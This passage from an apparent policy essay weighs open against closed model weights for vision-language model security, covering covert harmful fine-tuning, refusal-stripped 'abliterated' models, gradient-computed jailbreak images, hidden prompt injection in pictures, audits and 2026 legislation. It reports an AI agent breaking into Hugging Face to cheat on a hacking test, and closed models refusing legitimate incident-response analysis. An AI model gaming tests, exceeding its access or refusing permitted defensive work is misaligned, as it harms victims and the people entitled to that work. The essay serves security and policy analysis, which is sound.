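The evidence that GRAM resists attack is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, roughly 1/600 of the number used in O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also haven't tested how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their models handled only text, so nobody yet knows whether a module can isolate what a VLM learns from pictures as well as from words.

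Until such methods improve, developers can at least measure what others could do with the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it in 2025, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of abliterated versions, modified to suppress refusals, appeared after the release. According to the survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

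### Fine-tuning closed models through an API

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent harmful fine-tuning if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that several studies of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards used such services. A customer can also weaken refusals by accident, just as someone fine-tuning an open model can.

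Providers can check the uploaded examples, but attackers have found ways to hide what the examples are for. *Safety Offset Learning* describes two methods, both for text. One encodes harmful material so that each example looks innocent. The other uses only harmless requests to train the model into a behavior that later defeats its safeguards. Images would give attackers another place to hide harmful training material, so a provider that offers fine-tuning on images has more to check.

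The provider can still test the modified model before letting the customer use it, and can delete it later, because the model never left the provider's servers. The provider's usual filters and monitoring can cover it too.

Monitoring can also catch people who never fine-tune anything. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests passed through its servers.

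## Who argues for open, restricted or graduated access, and do the arguments hold?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can catch misuse that the developer of a downloadable model never sees. In July 2026, the American AI industry publicly debated how much that advantage matters. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, and according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese companies suspected of copying American models.

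### The case for open weights

Microsoft organised an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that 235 companies had signed it. Much of the letter concerns cost and competition, but the signatories also argue that open weights make AI more secure. Their claims are about AI in general, so they need checking against research on images.

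Supporters of open release argue that when weights are public, many teams can examine a model, find its flaws and build safeguards. Outside researchers have already done this for image attacks. They hardened CLIP against adversarial images, built a dataset to restore refusals, and studied why jailbreak images rarely transfer between models. They needed weights for all of this work.

The signatories also warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is too strong for flaws in how a product handles pictures, since outsiders found such flaws in closed products from Google, Genspark and Perplexity, all of which signed the letter. The warning fits computed pictures better, because outsiders can't search for them directly in a closed model.

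Advocates of open release also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. But more models don't necessarily mean more variety, because many open VLMs contain CLIP or a close relative. Nie and colleagues used only three CLIP encoders to make altered pictures that fooled models from ten product lines, open and closed.

Finally, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they don't think this justifies a ban.

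### The case for caution

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website three days after the letter was dated. He calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, and agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which has little to do with whether anyone publishes the weights.

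His second worry is misuse. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage", and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". His example is a capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

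Amodei opposes banning American companies from using open models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the test results should be used to determine whether open models carry extra risk.

His point about guardrails applies well to image jailbreaks, because the person running the model may want to remove its safeguards. It applies less well to prompt injection. A company that runs an open model doesn't want strangers to control its assistant, so it has good reason to install filters and leave them on.

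Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said in the autumn that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, answered that everyone can see an open model's flaws, but that this also lets people fix them. His answer depends on people being able to repair the flaws they see, and they often can't repair image flaws.

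### What each side stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's position is often predictable from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, sells access to closed models, and cheap open models could reduce its profits. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

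OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well. Both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet they eventually signed the letter. Both publish some open models, so restrictions would affect them too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory evaluation before release. A company can therefore support open weights and still want some of the testing that Amodei wants.

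### How far the comparison with software goes

The signatories say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire examined when this is true by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He started from two slogans that can't both always be right: the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity, and the Second World War warning that loose lips sink ships.

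| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open-source software | Facts already in the public domain |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information to share with selected people | Military secrets |

Under this scheme, the basic idea of a typographic attack is close to the public domain. Anyone can think of writing words in a picture, so describing the idea again changes little. A finished picture that jailbreaks a particular product falls under information to share selectively, because the provider needs it to repair the flaw but a criminal could upload it the same day.

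Swire also explains why secrecy often fails in computing. A hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks it, and loses its value if attackers can probe it easily and often. Anyone with an account can probe a closed VLM with readable text, so secrecy offers little protection against text attacks. Probing takes much more effort for someone trying to compute an attack image without gradients, so keeping the weights secret is more useful than the slogan suggests.

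Publishing weights also differs from publishing source code. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but a VLM consists of billions of numbers, with no single line to fix. An attacker can use the weights to compute gradients and, from them, a working attack image, sometimes in minutes. Those gradients don't reveal how to repair the model without side effects. The hardened version of CLIP required further training and made LLaVA worse at reading text.

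In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break Swire's comparison into smaller questions. They ask whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, whether attackers can use it, whether more people will look for a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard that fix would be to spread.

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. He showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each affected building.

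They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to image attacks, which exploit a digital system. But the answers to their questions differ from one image attack to another.

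| Attack | Would attackers know of it anyway? | How good is the fix? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that appears when a picture shrinks | Probably, since the technique dates from 2019 | Complete, if the product stops shrinking pictures | Each company whose product shrinks them |
| Readable instructions | Yes | Partial | The provider, or whoever runs a copy |
| Pictures computed on CLIP | Yes, because CLIP is public | Partial, with some loss of accuracy | The provider, or whoever runs a copy |
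| Pictures computed on the target itself | Only if someone has the weights | Partial, with some loss of accuracy | The provider, or whoever runs a copy |

The image-scaling flaw behaves like an ordinary software bug, so the case for disclosing it is strong. The case for openness is weaker for attack images computed on the target model itself, because publishing the weights makes the attack easy and no remedy is both inexpensive and complete.

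A rough formula shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that publishing a flaw multiplies the number of attacks by *k*. It also leads to a fix that stops a share *e* of the attacks on updated copies, and a share *c* of copies get the fix. If nobody would have produced the fix otherwise, the number of successful attacks changes by the factor

$$k(1 - ec)$$

Publication helps when this factor is below 1. A complete fix that reaches every copy brings it to 0, however many people learn about the flaw. If the fix reaches every copy but stops half of the attacks, the factor is 0.5*k*, so publication helps unless attacks at least double. If the same fix reaches 40% of copies, the factor is 0.8*k*, and a 25% rise in attacks cancels the benefit.

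Getting a fix to most copies of a popular open model could be difficult. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that by March 2026 Hugging Face held over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Correcting the original weights doesn't automatically correct any of them. With a closed model, a researcher can report the flaw privately and publish after the provider fixes it, which keeps *k* close to 1 until then.

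Supporters of openness can reply that withholding one more model achieves little because similar ones are already public. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this kind of argument aside and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible advice for models nobody has released yet. But CLIP is already public and can't be recalled, so a company that withholds a similar encoder today can do little to prevent the attacks CLIP already allows.

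They also point out that publishing knowledge matters most to people who can use it but couldn't have produced it. Model weights are a good example, because training a large VLM costs far more than running one. This is true for defenders too, since university researchers and small security companies could not have trained the models they study.

### When closed models refused to help defenders

The best-known example of defenders needing an open model comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in an attack that did not involve images. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

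Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the attacker's commands to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

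OpenAI acknowledged that its own closed models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on that test by finding its solutions.

The incident supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need a capable model they can run themselves. It also shows that withholding weights doesn't prevent harm when a developer loses control of its model. It is weaker evidence for releasing every model, because a provider could have avoided the refusals by giving approved investigators a version with fewer safeguards, though those investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against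 safety measures on hosted models. The company has an interest in openness, since it hosts open models and signed the July letter.

Something similar could happen after an image attack. If a company's assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in a picture, the company might ask a closed model to decode the picture or produce variants for testing, and a filter might block the request. GLM-5.2 couldn't help with the picture because it reads only text, so the company would need an open VLM and enough hardware to run it.

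### Releasing a model in stages

Several proposals fall between publishing a model's weights and withholding them entirely. One is for the developer to release the model in stages, so that a small group can find flaws before the public gets access.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019. It held back the larger versions for months because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students soon built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. For several months, a University of Washington team shared the weights of the larger version of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, only with researchers who asked by email. The team then published the weights.

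Staged release returned in 2026 with much more capable models. Z.AI had security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April so they could strengthen their own systems before wider release. These cases concerned fake text or hacking, so they don't show how many image flaws a staged release would catch.

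The benefit of graduated access for fixing image flaws depends on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. If it does, the early stages are its last chance to fix a flaw in every copy, so it should let testers optimize attack images against the model and fine-tune it, as anyone will be able to do later. If the model will stay behind an API, the developer can keep fixing it, and the early stages mainly protect the first public users.

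### Giving vetted people more access

A provider can also give approved researchers access that it denies to everyone else. They could test images paired with the most dangerous requests without being blocked. The provider could also let them turn off its filters, so that they could tell whether a fix had changed the model or only the software around it. This goes further than a safe harbour, which gives researchers no extra access.

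The most demanding version gives outside auditors white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors with this access find more problems, even in models the public can use only through an API. The table applies their levels of access to a VLM.

| Access | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Try readable text, ready-made pictures and pictures computed on other models |
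| Probabilities as well | Estimate gradients from many requests |
| Indirect white-box access | Compute pictures on the model, inspect visual tokens and fine-tune a copy, without being able to take the weights away |
| Full white-box access | The same, with the weights in hand |
| Background information | Check the training data, the company's own tests and the code that prepares pictures |

With access to gradients, auditors could optimize adversarial images against a closed VLM, a method that almost always works on open ones. They could also attack the visual tokens directly, which is faster and can reveal weaknesses that optimizing images would miss. Auditors could then trace a failure to the encoder, connector or language model, and the provider could train the model on the images they found. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its own attacks, which shows how useful strong attacks can be for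 fixing a model.

Giving auditors access to a model risks a leak, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. The provider could run the auditors' programs on its own servers and return only the results. It could also give them a mock model to develop their tests on, then run those tests on the real one. Auditors could work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities, or sign confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign.

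None of these arrangements is perfectly safe. Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate results could let someone reconstruct the weights. Image audits carry a further risk because a computed jailbreak is a small picture file. If one leaked before the provider fixed the flaw, anyone could upload it to the public product without access to the weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* describes outside audits of leading closed models as almost entirely black-box at the time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is still useful because auditors can query an AI system as often as they like, the method works regardless of the system's internals, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. The history of image flaws supports both papers. Trail of Bits and Brave found flaws in finished products that an auditor studying only the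 weights would have missed, but neither company's method could have found an image attack that depends on gradients.

### Testing before release

Amodei's main proposal is mandatory testing. The United States already has a voluntary testing programme, created by an executive order of June 2026, under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the decision, that in August the White House told American companies it would not apply the programme to open-weight models from their Chinese rivals.

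The exemption leaves out open-weight models, for which early testing matters most because a provider can still repair a closed model after release. But it would be hard to make foreign developers hand over a model early. To get around this, CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, proposes that the Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and set testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. A quick warning could reach hosting companies before they offer the model to millions of people.

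The choice of test matters as much as its timing. A regulator learns very little from testing whether an open VLM can be jailbroken, because an attacker with the weights can nearly always do it. A more useful test would measure what the model can do without its refusals, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Amodei's proposal is closer to this, since he wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

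Such tests could still miss prompt injection. A model could pass every biology test and still obey instructions written in pale lettering on any hotel picture. Testers would have to give the model email and browsing tools, show it pictures containing hostile instructions and count how often it obeyed them.

Some officials oppose any mandatory rules. The Straits Times quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, as saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Image attacks do change quickly enough to make a fixed set of test images outdated, as the results for successive versions of Claude Opus showed. That is a reason to let testers adapt their attacks rather than to abandon testing.

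### What the law says about open weights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from other developers. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

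The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which is presumed if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Reporting will be harder for open-weight developers, because they can't see what happens when other people run the model on their own machines.

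As of early December 2026 the United States has no comparable law, but Congress is considering several proposals with different aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes one that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* describes another, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to slow down or shut down dangerous models. Interpreted strictly, that requirement would make it very hard to publish a large model, because no company can shut down downloaded copies.

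In November two Republican US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, so they don't oppose open weights in general.

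Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban on freely downloadable models could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

The chairs are mainly concerned about national security and dependence on China, but a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how well it resists image attacks. In *PHANTOM*, ready-made attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than against five of the six Chinese open models. The shared evaluation facilities could do more than the bans to address image flaws if they tested models from every country with images as well as text. The chairs may struggle to get any of this adopted because the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

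Three stronger bills were under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing. A White House body, the SI Force, has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If those auditors get only ordinary customer access, they won't be able to compute attack images on the closed models they examine.

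Government evaluators inside a company could in principle use a VLM's weights to test it before anyone outside the company had them. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.
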